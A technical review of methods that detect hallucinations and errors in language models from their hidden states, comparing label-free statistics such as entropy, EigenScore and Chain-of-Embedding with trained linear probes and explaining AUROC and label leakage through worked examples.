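# Activation statistics versus linear probes for detecting errors in language models

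## Hidden states, kinds of error and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Some of what it writes is false, and the false sentences usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can also examine the millions of numbers the network computes to produce each word, some of which may differ when the answer is wrong. Error detection from internal states means looking for such differences and using them to flag likely errors.

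Researchers detect errors from hidden states in two ways. Some use a hand-designed statistic, such as the length of the hidden-state vector, which they compute with a formula chosen in advance. Others train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, with weights learned from examples labeled right or wrong.

A linear probe and an activation statistic can take the same vector as input and still perform very differently. On the same examples, a probe can separate right from wrong almost perfectly while a statistic computed by a formula does no better than chance. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, say they turned to probes because label-free scores performed weakly. (A hallucination is fluent output that conflicts with the facts or lacks support in the text the model was working from.) Why a formula misses information that the vector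 holds depends on what the vector is, what counts as an error and how the detector is scored. Published comparisons differ on all three.

### From tokens to a single vector

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

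*state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output*

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel in which what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token after a given layer.

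Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state. Counting the embedding, each token has 33 vectors, so a ten-token sentence yields 330 vectors, or about 1.35 million numbers. The architecture doesn't give any single coordinate a fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting aside some details of normalization, the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it. Such a rotation would not change a vector's length, but a probe's weights would have to be rotated too for the probe to give the same output.

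After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of uncertainty methods, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that the rescaling discards the vector's length. Doubling every coordinate of the final state therefore leaves the prediction unchanged.

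A detector has to get from all these vectors to one score. Usually the researcher picks a layer and then reduces the many token vectors at that layer to one. The commonest choice is to keep only the last token's vector. Attention runs backwards only, so the last position is the one place that can draw on the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from it. The main alternative is the average over *T* tokens:

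*average state = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T*

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, try both, reasoning that deeper models may spread a sign of error over many positions. They average over the whole prompt, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, average over only the response tokens. *Latent Undertow* (2026) covers further options, such as taking the maximum over positions or weighting them with a trained component.

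Averaging hidden states over twenty tokens reduces a shift that occurs at only one of them to a twentieth of its size, although it also reduces unrelated variation between tokens. It also matters whether lengths are computed before or after averaging. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) each have length 5, so their average length is 5, but the average of the vectors is the zero vector, which has length 0.

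### Three targets that share a name

Some studies define an error as a wrong answer supplied by a benchmark (a standard set of test items). In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gives models the words "The capital of France is" followed once by "Paris" and once by "Berlin". For TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, Aiersilan pairs the correct choice with a wrong one drawn at random. Because the model writes neither answer, the label depends only on the text and is the same for every model.

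A second target is a mistake planted in the context. Goel and colleagues build multi-step arithmetic problems and replace the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a value that is off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The model then continues from there. Planted-error detection means determining whether the context contains a mistake. For problems the model solves correctly when they are unaltered, one can also ask whether the mistake reaches the final answer. The two results can differ because a model may recover from a wrong intermediate value, and Goel and colleagues score them separately.

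Another kind of error is the model's own wrong answer. The model writes an answer, which is then marked correct or incorrect. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), the answer is a tool call, a structured request to an outside program, and the label records whether the call is correct. The label depends on the model as well as the question, since another model may get the same question right. It also depends on the marking rule. "10 cents" and "$0.10" match if the rule compares meaning, but not if it compares characters. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave the rule unstated and then compare results obtained under different rules.

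These targets can differ even when they label the same hidden state. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) has a model read a supplied program and judge whether it is correct. One label records whether the program is correct, and the other records whether the model's verdict is correct. If a model approved every program, its verdict would be wrong exactly when the program was wrong, so the two labels would match. If it rejected every program, its verdict would be wrong exactly when the program was correct, so a perfect detector of incorrect programs would rank the verdicts backwards. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and the term "error detection" doesn't specify which label a study used.

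### Supplied-answer and own-answer tests

In a supplied-answer test, the benchmark provides the right or wrong answer and the model only reads it. In an own-answer test, the model writes the answer and a grader judges it. The names vary between papers. Lee and colleagues refer to a paired-example setting, and Aiersilan to a paired-label protocol. Hussain and Kantarcioglu contrast "live-generation" benchmarks with "teacher-forced" ones, by which they mean prompts that contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer.

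A good result on one test need not hold on the other, for several reasons.

A supplied wrong answer may be one to which the model would give almost no probability, whereas the wrong answers in an own-answer test are ones the model produced despite any tendency it has to favor true statements. The model's own wrong answers may well be harder to detect.

Supplied answers also come from a person or a second model. If that writer phrases false answers slightly differently from true ones, a detector can score well on phrasing alone. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include a control for this, a score that compares the words of the two answers and uses nothing from inside the model.

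Question difficulty is a confound in tests that use the model's own answers. The model's errors are concentrated on hard questions, so a detector can do well by recognising those questions. That is good enough for some uses, but it is different from recognising that a particular answer is wrong. Supplied pairs avoid this confound because each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

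Some detectors cannot work on supplied pairs. EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers are spread, uses only the question and gives one score per question. If each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, both cases get the same score, so the scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. (Drawing fresh samples each time only adds noise.) Aiersilan writes that sampling methods and probes address "different questions" under this protocol, and expects sampling methods to recover some of their strength when the model writes the answer. Failure on supplied pairs is therefore poor evidence against this kind of method, and success on them is limited evidence for a probe. Lee and colleagues confine their claims to that setting.

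### Norm, entropy and AUROC

The norm of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It does not depend on the vector's direction. The vector (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5, and the vectors (4, 3) and (−3, 4) point in other directions but also have norm 5.

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

*H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and a single certain token gives 0. Output entropy applies the formula to the model's next-token probabilities, and attention entropy applies it to the weights with which a token attends to earlier tokens. Entropy ignores which option holds the probability, a limitation much like the norm's. The output entropy is 0.47 bits whether a model gives Paris 0.9 and Berlin 0.1 or the reverse.

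Most studies compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct case, with a tie counted as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and a useless one gets 0.5 on average. Suppose a detector gives three errors the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct cases the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The error at 0.9 outranks all three correct cases, and the other two errors each outrank two. Seven of the nine pairs of an error and a correct case are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

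AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the 0.9 to 900 would leave the result at 7/9, and changing the base of the logarithm in an entropy has no effect either. AUROC therefore can't be used to decide where to set an alarm, or whether a score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of error. Liang and colleagues mention the opposite case, a detector that reports the model's overall accuracy for every answer. Its figures match the true frequency exactly, but it can't rank the answers because they all get the same score.

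An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank errors below correct answers. Reversing the order in the example gives an AUROC of 2/9. Reversing the score fixes the problem, but labels are needed to discover that it should be reversed. A probe learns its direction from its training examples. A hand-designed statistic gets its direction from a hypothesis, such as that high entropy goes with error, and unlabelled data can't show whether that hypothesis is backwards for a particular model or dataset. A researcher who finds a test AUROC of 0.3 and reports 0.7 has therefore used the test labels. Choosing to reverse a score before seeing the results doesn't require labels. Goel and colleagues, for example, flip the sign of the model's confidence in its top token because low confidence should accompany a mistake.

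An AUROC slightly above or below 0.5 may be noise. With forty errors and forty correct cases, about the size of Aiersilan's test set for each probe, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.065, so values of 0.44 or 0.56 could easily occur by chance.

### What differs between one detector and another

A probe and a raw entropy differ in more than one respect, and any of the differences could explain a gap between their scores.

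Detectors differ in whether their rule is a fixed formula or contains learned weights, and in whether it uses a summary number or the full vector. A summary can discard the information needed to detect an error. Liang and colleagues state the condition exactly: if two internal states produce the same summary but have different labels, no rule that uses only the summary can recover the label, however much training data is available. A rule that uses the full vector avoids this limit, but it must find the useful coordinates among thousands, many of them irrelevant, from a finite number of examples. A particular method may therefore fail to recover information that the vector contains.

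The third difference is whether the method uses error labels, which the other two don't always determine. Some methods learn a direction in the full vector from unlabelled examples, and some formulas with no learned weights still use labels indirectly. For example, Aiersilan computes attention entropy at three layers and reports the best one, which can only be identified with labels.

| Detector | Works from | Rule | Error labels |
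|---|---|---|---|
| Norm or entropy, used as it stands | One summary number | Fixed formula | None |
| Fitted statistics | Several summary numbers | Learned weights | Yes |
| Direction found without labels | Full vector | Learned weights | None |
| Linear probe | Full vector | Learned weights | Yes |

The methods in the first and last rows differ in every respect, so if the probe performs better, the reason might be its richer input, its learned weights, or its training on error labels. Fitted statistics, which are hand-designed statistics combined by a classifier trained on error labels, are a fairer comparison because they use the same labels as the probe and differ from it in their input.

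## How hand-designed statistics are computed

A hand-designed statistic is based on a guess about how a model's internals differ when its answer is wrong, such as that the model spreads its probability over more tokens. A formula turns the internals into one number, which should be higher or lower for wrong answers if the guess is right. Most of the formulas below need only one run of the model over a prompt and its answer, but EigenScore and effective rank need about ten answers to the same prompt.

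### One hidden state

The simplest statistic is the norm of the activation vector h, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²). Using it as an error score means assuming either that wrong answers come with longer vectors or that they come with shorter ones, and someone has to choose between these assumptions.

Coordinate entropy measures how evenly the coordinates share the vector's length. One version turns the squared coordinates into shares that add up to 1 and takes their Shannon entropy:

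*pᵢ = hᵢ² / ‖h‖², H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

For the activation vector (3, 4), the coordinates' shares of the squared norm are 0.36 and 0.64, and the entropy of these shares is 0.94 bits. This statistic is based on the guess that a confident state concentrates on a few coordinates. Doubling the vector, swapping its coordinates, or reversing a sign leaves the entropy unchanged, so the formula discards the norm and most of the information about direction.

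Coordinate entropy depends on the choice of axes. For example, rotating the vector (3, 4) onto the first axis gives (5, 0), whose coordinate entropy is 0. The whole-model rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe could therefore change every coordinate entropy while leaving the model's behavior almost unchanged.

### Next-token probabilities

Output entropy and log-probability are both based on the assumption that a model is less sure when it is wrong. Entropy is calculated from the whole distribution, regardless of which token the model goes on to write, while log-probability depends only on the written token. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Berlin 0.1, and random sampling picks Berlin, the entropy is as low as if it had picked Paris, but the log-probability is much lower.

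To score a whole answer of *T* tokens, researchers usually average:

*score = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | everything before it)*

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this perplexity in *INSIDE*. Strictly, it is the logarithm of perplexity, but both rank answers in the same order. The average doesn't show which tokens were uncertain. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets the same score as one with 1, 1 and 0.36, because both sets multiply to 0.36. In the second answer, all the uncertainty is in one token, which may be the name or date the question asks for.

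Length-normalized entropy averages the same quantity over several sampled answers. The energy score uses the raw token scores, before the model converts them to probabilities:

*energy = −τ log Σ exp(raw score / τ)*

Here τ is a constant that the user sets. Adding 5 to every raw score lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so energy reflects the overall level of the raw scores and the probabilities do not. That level may or may not be related to truth.

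These scores all take little compute, but they miss mistakes that a model makes confidently. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) looks for an alternative because models often remain highly confident while hallucinating.

### Attention weights

The attention part of each layer has several heads, and each head has its own weights over the earlier tokens. Aiersilan computes the entropy of the last answer token's weights in each head, then averages over the heads. The assumption is that diffuse attention means the model has found no clear evidence for the answer.

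Attention entropy doesn't depend on which tokens a head attends to. A head that puts all its weight on the token containing the answer has entropy 0, and so does a head that puts all its weight on a comma. The maximum entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, so it rises with the length of the text, from 3.3 bits for ten tokens to 10 bits for 1,024.

In *LLM-Check* (2024), Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues use a different summary, the attention score. For *m* tokens and *n* heads it is the average logarithm of the weight that each token gives to itself:

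*attention score = (1/mn) Σ over heads Σ over tokens log(weight of token j on token j)*

The score is based on the determinant of the matrix of attention weights. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The score therefore doesn't use any of the weights between different tokens.

Published accounts disagree about whether higher attention scores indicate hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) associates hallucination with higher scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) holds that high self-attention suggests the model is building coherently on its previous step, and that weaker diagonal attention may indicate hallucination. Both readings seem reasonable, so data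 are needed before trusting either.

### Movement between layers

Another family follows the hidden state from layer to layer. The best-known member is Chain-of-Embedding, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*. They average the token vectors of the answer at each layer, which gives a chain of states h₀, h₁, …, h_L, and measure two things at every step: the distance *M* between neighboring states and the angle *A* between them. The version called CoE-R divides each by the corresponding value for the whole journey and subtracts:

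*CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [ M(h_ℓ, h_ℓ₊₁) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(h_ℓ, h_ℓ₊₁) / A(h₀, h_L) ]*

For example, a chain might run from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 1). Each step has length 1 and the direct distance is 1.41, so the average distance ratio is 0.71. Each step covers 45 of the 90 degrees between the ends, so the average angle ratio is 0.5, and CoE-R is 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21. If the middle state were (0.5, 0.5), on the straight line between the ends, CoE-R would be 0. A higher CoE-R means the answer is more likely to be right. The idea is that the chain takes a longer detour when the answer is correct, by analogy with slow, deliberate thinking in people.

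The second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length *M* at angle *A*, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. It doesn't divide by the overall change, so it also depends on the absolute size of the steps. Wang and colleagues designed it because one abnormally large term can dominate CoE-R. They originally claimed an average AUROC gain of about 8 per cent over the best of ten label-free methods, with a computation that takes milliseconds.

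Both versions keep the sizes of the steps and discard where the steps lead. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, that have identical CoE-C scores although their hidden states follow visibly different paths. The paper's alternative method includes circular variance. It rescales the state at every layer to length 1, averages these vectors and subtracts the length of the average from 1. The result is 0 when the states at all layers point the same way. The method feeds each token's circular variance, output entropy and a separate measure of spread across layers into a small network trained on error labels.

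HalluShift is another method that combines formulas with a trained network. Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HalluShift*, compare states two layers apart, using the cosine of the angle between them:

*cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)*

Here a·b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The method also turns each state into a set of probabilities and computes the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to rearrange one set into the other. It adds features of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability that the most likely token has at any position in the answer. A two-layer network, trained on 75 per cent of the labeled answers in the main experiments, turns the features into a score. The reported AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7B are between 0.88 and 0.90.

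Hussain and Kantarcioglu also use the name HalluShift for a much smaller method. It computes one cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b), between the state 60 per cent of the way through the network and the state at 85 per cent. It has no trained network, and they count it as label-free. A poor result for this distance is therefore not evidence against the full method, and the full method's results don't show that the distance works by itself.

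The ICR score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) looks at the update itself, the difference between a token's state after a layer and its state before. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, want to know whether an update came mainly from attention or from the feed-forward part, which they treat as a store of learned facts. They proceed in three steps:

1. Measure how far the update points along the hidden state of each token in the context, and convert these lengths to probabilities.
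2. Average the attention weights over all heads, which gives a second set of probabilities over the same tokens.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets *P* and *Q*, using only the tokens with the most attention.

The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two sets minus the average of their entropies:

*JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2*

It ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues interpret a small value as an update driven by attention and a large one as an update driven by the feed-forward part. This interpretation is loose because an attention head multiplies each earlier state by its own weight matrices before adding the result to the stream. An update that came entirely from attention could therefore still point away from the states it drew on.

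The ICR score is a fixed formula. Used alone on the HaluEval benchmark, it reached a peak AUROC of 0.77 at layer 11 of Qwen2.5. The ICR Probe is a learned detector that averages the score over tokens to get one number per layer, then passes these numbers to a four-layer network with fewer than 16,000 weights, trained on error labels. The probe had the highest AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset in the original tests.

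### Spread over the tokens of one answer

The other score in *LLM-Check*, the hidden score, measures how widely the token vectors at one layer spread out. Write down the dot product of every pair of token vectors in a table, *G*. Its determinant is the squared volume of the box that has these vectors as edges, and the hidden score for *m* tokens is

*hidden score = (1/m) log det(G) = (1/m) Σ log λᵢ*

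where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *G*, numbers that describe how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Two tokens with states (3, 4) and (4, 3) nearly line up. Their determinant is 25 × 25 − 24 × 24 = 49, and with natural logarithms the score is 1.95. If the second state is (−4, 3) instead, the two are at right angles, the determinant is 625 and the score is 3.22. Since every vector here has norm 5, the norms alone would show no difference. But doubling all the vectors also raises the hidden score, by 1.39, so it mixes length with spread.

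The method is based on the assumption that hallucinated text has a more diffuse representation. It requires running a model once over the finished text, and a substitute can be used if the model that wrote the text isn't available. Sriramanan and colleagues reported better detection than earlier methods and speedups of up to 45 and 450 times.

Yeats and colleagues compared the hidden score and attention score with matrix entropy, which divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues and takes the Shannon entropy of the results. They constructed several kinds of wrong answers and had Llama-3.1-8B read them. When a response repeated itself with contradictory numbers, the hidden score and attention score ranked nearly all such responses as less likely to be wrong than correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.03 and 0.08, while matrix entropy reached 1.00. When a response broke off early, the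 hidden score and attention score both reached 0.83, while matrix entropy fell to 0.39.

Text length could explain both reversals, since repetition lengthens a response and truncation shortens it. The maximum matrix entropy, log *m*, rises with length. The hidden score is an average, and a new token contributes less to it if the token's state resembles a mixture of the earlier ones. A token's attention to itself also tends to shrink as attention is divided among more tokens. Measuring length alone might have detected these two kinds of error nearly as well.

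The scores also vary by subject, so a correct history answer can look worse than a wrong multiplication. Yeats and colleagues correct for this by changing the number in the answer six times, recomputing the statistic each time, and measuring how many standard deviations the original lies from the average of the altered versions. This helps a lot in their tests, but it requires six more runs and an answer with a key number that one can find and change.

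### Spread across sampled answers

EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, applies the determinant to different answers. The model answers the same question *K* times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and each answer contributes one vector, the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer. From each vector one subtracts the mean of that vector's own coordinates. The dot products of the results form a *K* × *K* table Σ, and

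*EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI)*

where αI adds a small number α to each diagonal entry. Chen and colleagues use *K* = 10 and α = 0.001. Without α, two identical answers would give a determinant of 0, which has no logarithm.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" twice, and its activation vector is (1, −1, 0) when it answers "Sydney" and (0, 1, −1) when it answers "Canberra". The coordinates of each vector sum to zero, so subtracting their mean from each coordinate changes nothing.

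If the model says Sydney both times, every dot product is 2. With α added, the table has 2.001 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. The determinant is 2.001² − 2² = 0.004, its natural logarithm is −5.52, and half of that gives an EigenScore of −2.76.

If the model answers Sydney once and Canberra once, the diagonal entries are still 2.001, but the dot product of the two different vectors is −1. The determinant is 2.001² − 1 = 3.004, its logarithm is 1.10, and the EigenScore is 0.55. The higher score is a warning that the model may be wrong.

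If the model outputs "Canberra" both times, every dot product is again 2 and the EigenScore is again −2.76. EigenScore measures how much the answers vary, so a wrong answer repeated every time gets the same low score as a repeated right answer and is not flagged as an error.

Sriramanan and colleagues object that models often repeat similar errors. Chen and colleagues add feature clipping, which cuts off the most extreme 0.2 per cent of values at each end for every coordinate near the output, to try to make the model less overconfident. Clipping can help only if it makes the repeated errors vary, and it raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points across the methods they tried it on.

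Without clipping, the opposite vectors (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) score −2.76, the same as two copies of (1, −1, 0), because they lie on one line and the parallelogram they span has no area. Aiersilan's version first subtracts the average answer vector from each answer vector, so it gives opposite vectors a different score from identical ones. It also uses the final layer instead of the middle one. Two papers that report an "EigenScore" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

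In 2024, Chen and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art detection on several question-answering benchmarks, with an AUROC up to 8.9 points higher than that of a score that compares the wording of the answers.

Effective rank removes the dependence on vector length. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, put the vectors from the sampled answers side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σᵢ, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the table of dot products. Then

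*pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)*

For the two Sydneys, the singular values are 2 and 0, and the effective rank is 1. For Sydney and Canberra, the singular values are 1.73 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.93. The effective rank can be read roughly as the number of different answers the model might give, and doubling all the vectors doesn't change it. The method can also include states from several layers for each answer. It came first in eight of the twelve original comparisons, although its average lead over EigenScore was below 0.01 for each model. Two Canberras also have an effective rank of 1, so this formula can't detect repeated errors either. The paper acknowledges that hallucinations can occur at low uncertainty, for example when the model has learned outdated information.

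### Dependence between prompt and answer

HIDE assumes that a hallucinated answer is only weakly related to its prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues use a separate program to pick up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the answer, and take the hidden states of these words at the middle layer. They make one table of the similarities between every pair of prompt keywords and another for the answer keywords, using *k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)*, which is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 for distant ones. The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) then compares the two tables. It is large when pairs that are similar in one table tend to be similar in the other, and HIDE treats a low value as a sign of hallucination.

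In theory, HSIC is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. This result applies to paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. HIDE selects keywords from the prompt and the answer separately, so there is no natural reason to pair the third keyword of the prompt with the third keyword of the answer.

Short answers are also a problem, because the standard formula needs at least four pairs. Chatterjee and colleagues modify it to work with fewer, but with one keyword on each side the modified score is always 0, which indicates complete independence. With two on each side, the score is one quarter of the similarity between the prompt's keywords times the similarity between the answer's keywords, so the calculation never compares the prompt with the answer.

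The 2025 HIDE paper reports an average AUROC about 29 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best other single-run method. It also reports that HIDE scored about 3 per cent higher than methods that sample several answers, while using roughly half the computing time.

### Labels inside "training-free" methods

None of the raw formulas has weights to train, but published procedures often use error labels somewhere else.

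| Method | Answers needed | A high score suggests | How error labels enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, log-probability | 1 | Error | Not at all, if the direction is assumed |
| Attention entropy | 1 | Error | Choice of the best of three layers |
| Hidden and attention scores | 1 | Error, with some dispute | Choice of layer and threshold |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 1 | Correct answer | Signs of the distance and angle terms |
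| HalluShift, original version | 1 | Error | Trained network; number of layers between states |
| ICR Probe | 1 | Correct answer | Trained network |
| EigenScore, effective rank | About 10 | Error | Not in the formula |
| HIDE | 1 | Correct answer | Not in the formula; middle layer fixed beforehand |

Chain-of-Embedding is the clearest example of a statistic whose signs were chosen using labeled data. Its designers call it label-free, and computing it for a new answer requires no label. But they decided to add distance and subtract angle after comparing labeled right and wrong answers from one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Those signs don't always work for other models. On mathematics questions with the older Qwen1.5-7B, the CoE-R version of the score had an AUROC of 0.38, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Srey and colleagues also found that the pattern changed between two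 models.

Researchers can also use labels to choose the layer. For each statistic and kind of error, Yeats and colleagues report the highest AUROC over all 32 layers of the model. This maximum is inflated by chance. With forty errors and forty correct cases, the best of 32 independent useless scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.63. Neighboring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Choosing the layer on one set of labeled examples and testing on another avoids this problem. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* does this for both *LLM-Check* scores, which makes the test fair but means the detector now needs labels.

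A detector needs a threshold to accept or reject an answer. Calculating accuracy also requires one, but calculating AUROC does not. For their accuracy figures on TruthfulQA, Chen and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances detected errors against false alarms, which requires labels. Aiersilan's accuracy figures for EigenScore and attention entropy also use thresholds chosen with labels.

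## How linear probes are trained

Training a linear probe means finding a weight for each coordinate of the hidden state so that errors get higher weighted sums than correct answers. This is difficult because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, while a study may have only a few hundred labeled answers.

### From labeled answers to an error score

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tries to predict whether a model's program will fail before the model has written any of it. The procedure is typical:

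1. Collect hidden states. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reads 444 programming tasks, and Di Cicco saves the state of the last prompt token, which has 2,560 coordinates, at each of layers 29 to 36.
2. Label them. The model writes one program per task and unit tests check it; 266 programs fail.
3. Standardize. Subtract each coordinate's average and divide by its standard deviation, using averages and deviations from the training tasks only.
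4. Compress. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the coordinates with the directions along which the states vary most, keeping enough of them to cover 95 per cent of the variance.
5. Fit a logistic regression, choosing the layer and the strength of its penalty within the training tasks.
6. Score the fifth of the tasks that the probe has never seen.

Over 50 random splits the average AUROC was 0.881.

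Many studies train the probe without first compressing the hidden states with PCA. PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but separates errors well. In Lee and colleagues' data, the mean shift accounts for less than 3 per cent of the total variance. Logistic regression on that data reached an AUROC of 0.929 with the 100 leading PCA directions and 0.952 with the full hidden state.

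Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability:

*p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight per coordinate and *b* is a constant. The computer searches for the *w* and *b* that minimize

*loss = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + ‖w‖² / 2C*

where *y* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If the weighted sum (including *b*) is 2, then *p* is 0.88. That example adds 0.13 to the loss if the answer really is an error and 2.13 if it is correct, so confident mistakes cost the most. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of *w*. A smaller *C* makes it stronger. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) sets *C* to 1, while Lee and colleagues use 0.001.

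The penalty matters most when coordinates outnumber examples. For example, if two training examples have hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), their scores are the two weights, so some choice of signs fits any labels, including random ones. With 2,560 coordinates, a probe can generally fit any labels on 355 training tasks too. Once the fit is perfect, multiplying all the weights by ten lowers the loss further, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. The penalty stops this growth and also discourages weights that separate the training examples by tiny differences, because tiny differences need large weights to have any effect. This is one reason to standardize the coordinates first. Otherwise, a coordinate measured on a small scale would need a larger weight, and so incur a larger penalty, to have the same influence.

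When Lee and colleagues changed *C* from 1 to 0.001 on instruction-tuned models, AUROC at the best layer rose from 0.935 to 0.957. That gain is as large as many of those claimed for new detector designs.

The penalty also amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *C*. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) makes the same kind of assumption for linear regression.

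### Choosing a direction

Logistic regression is one of three common ways to get *w*. The simplest is the difference of means, which uses the mean shift itself:

*w = μ_error − μ_correct*

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean shift for the way the coordinates vary together:

*w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_error − μ_correct)*

Σ is the covariance matrix within the two classes, which measures how much each coordinate varies among errors and among correct answers, and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. This *w* maximizes the squared gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each class (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). If all coordinates vary equally and independently, LDA and the difference of means give the same direction.

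Suppose errors raise the first of two coordinates by 1 on average and leave the second unchanged, so the mean shift is (1, 0). Both coordinates also depend on the question's topic, which tends to move them up or down together. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

The difference of means scores an answer by its first coordinate alone. Errors score 1 higher on average, and the standard deviation within each class is also 1. LDA gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), so the score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. Errors still score 1 higher on average, but the subtraction cancels much of the topic noise. The variance within each class falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and the standard deviation to 0.6. If the coordinates are normally distributed, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

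The second coordinate carries no information about errors by itself, but the probe gives it a large weight. A large probe weight therefore doesn't show that errors change that coordinate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "pattern" for the direction in which hidden states move, here (1, 0), and "filter" for the direction that best detects the change, here (1, −0.8).

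LDA would be the obvious choice if Σ were known. With 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than coordinates the estimated matrix has no inverse. Shrinkage LDA gets around this by blending the estimate with a simple matrix that treats all coordinates as independent. On the same supplied answers, Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.834 from the mean shift, 0.920 from shrinkage LDA and 0.952 from logistic regression. (Their tables put the 0.834 under "Fisher", a name that usually means LDA.)

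Logistic regression does not estimate Σ. With a very strong penalty, its direction approaches the difference between the class means in standardized coordinates. A weaker penalty lets it correct for correlated noise as far as the training examples allow. Removing the mean shift from the training states makes the two class averages equal, and the loss is then lowest when every weight is zero. Lee and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.499 after such a removal and took it as evidence that the mean shift is necessary for detection. But a logistic probe would score near 0.5 after this removal on any model, because its weights would be close to zero.

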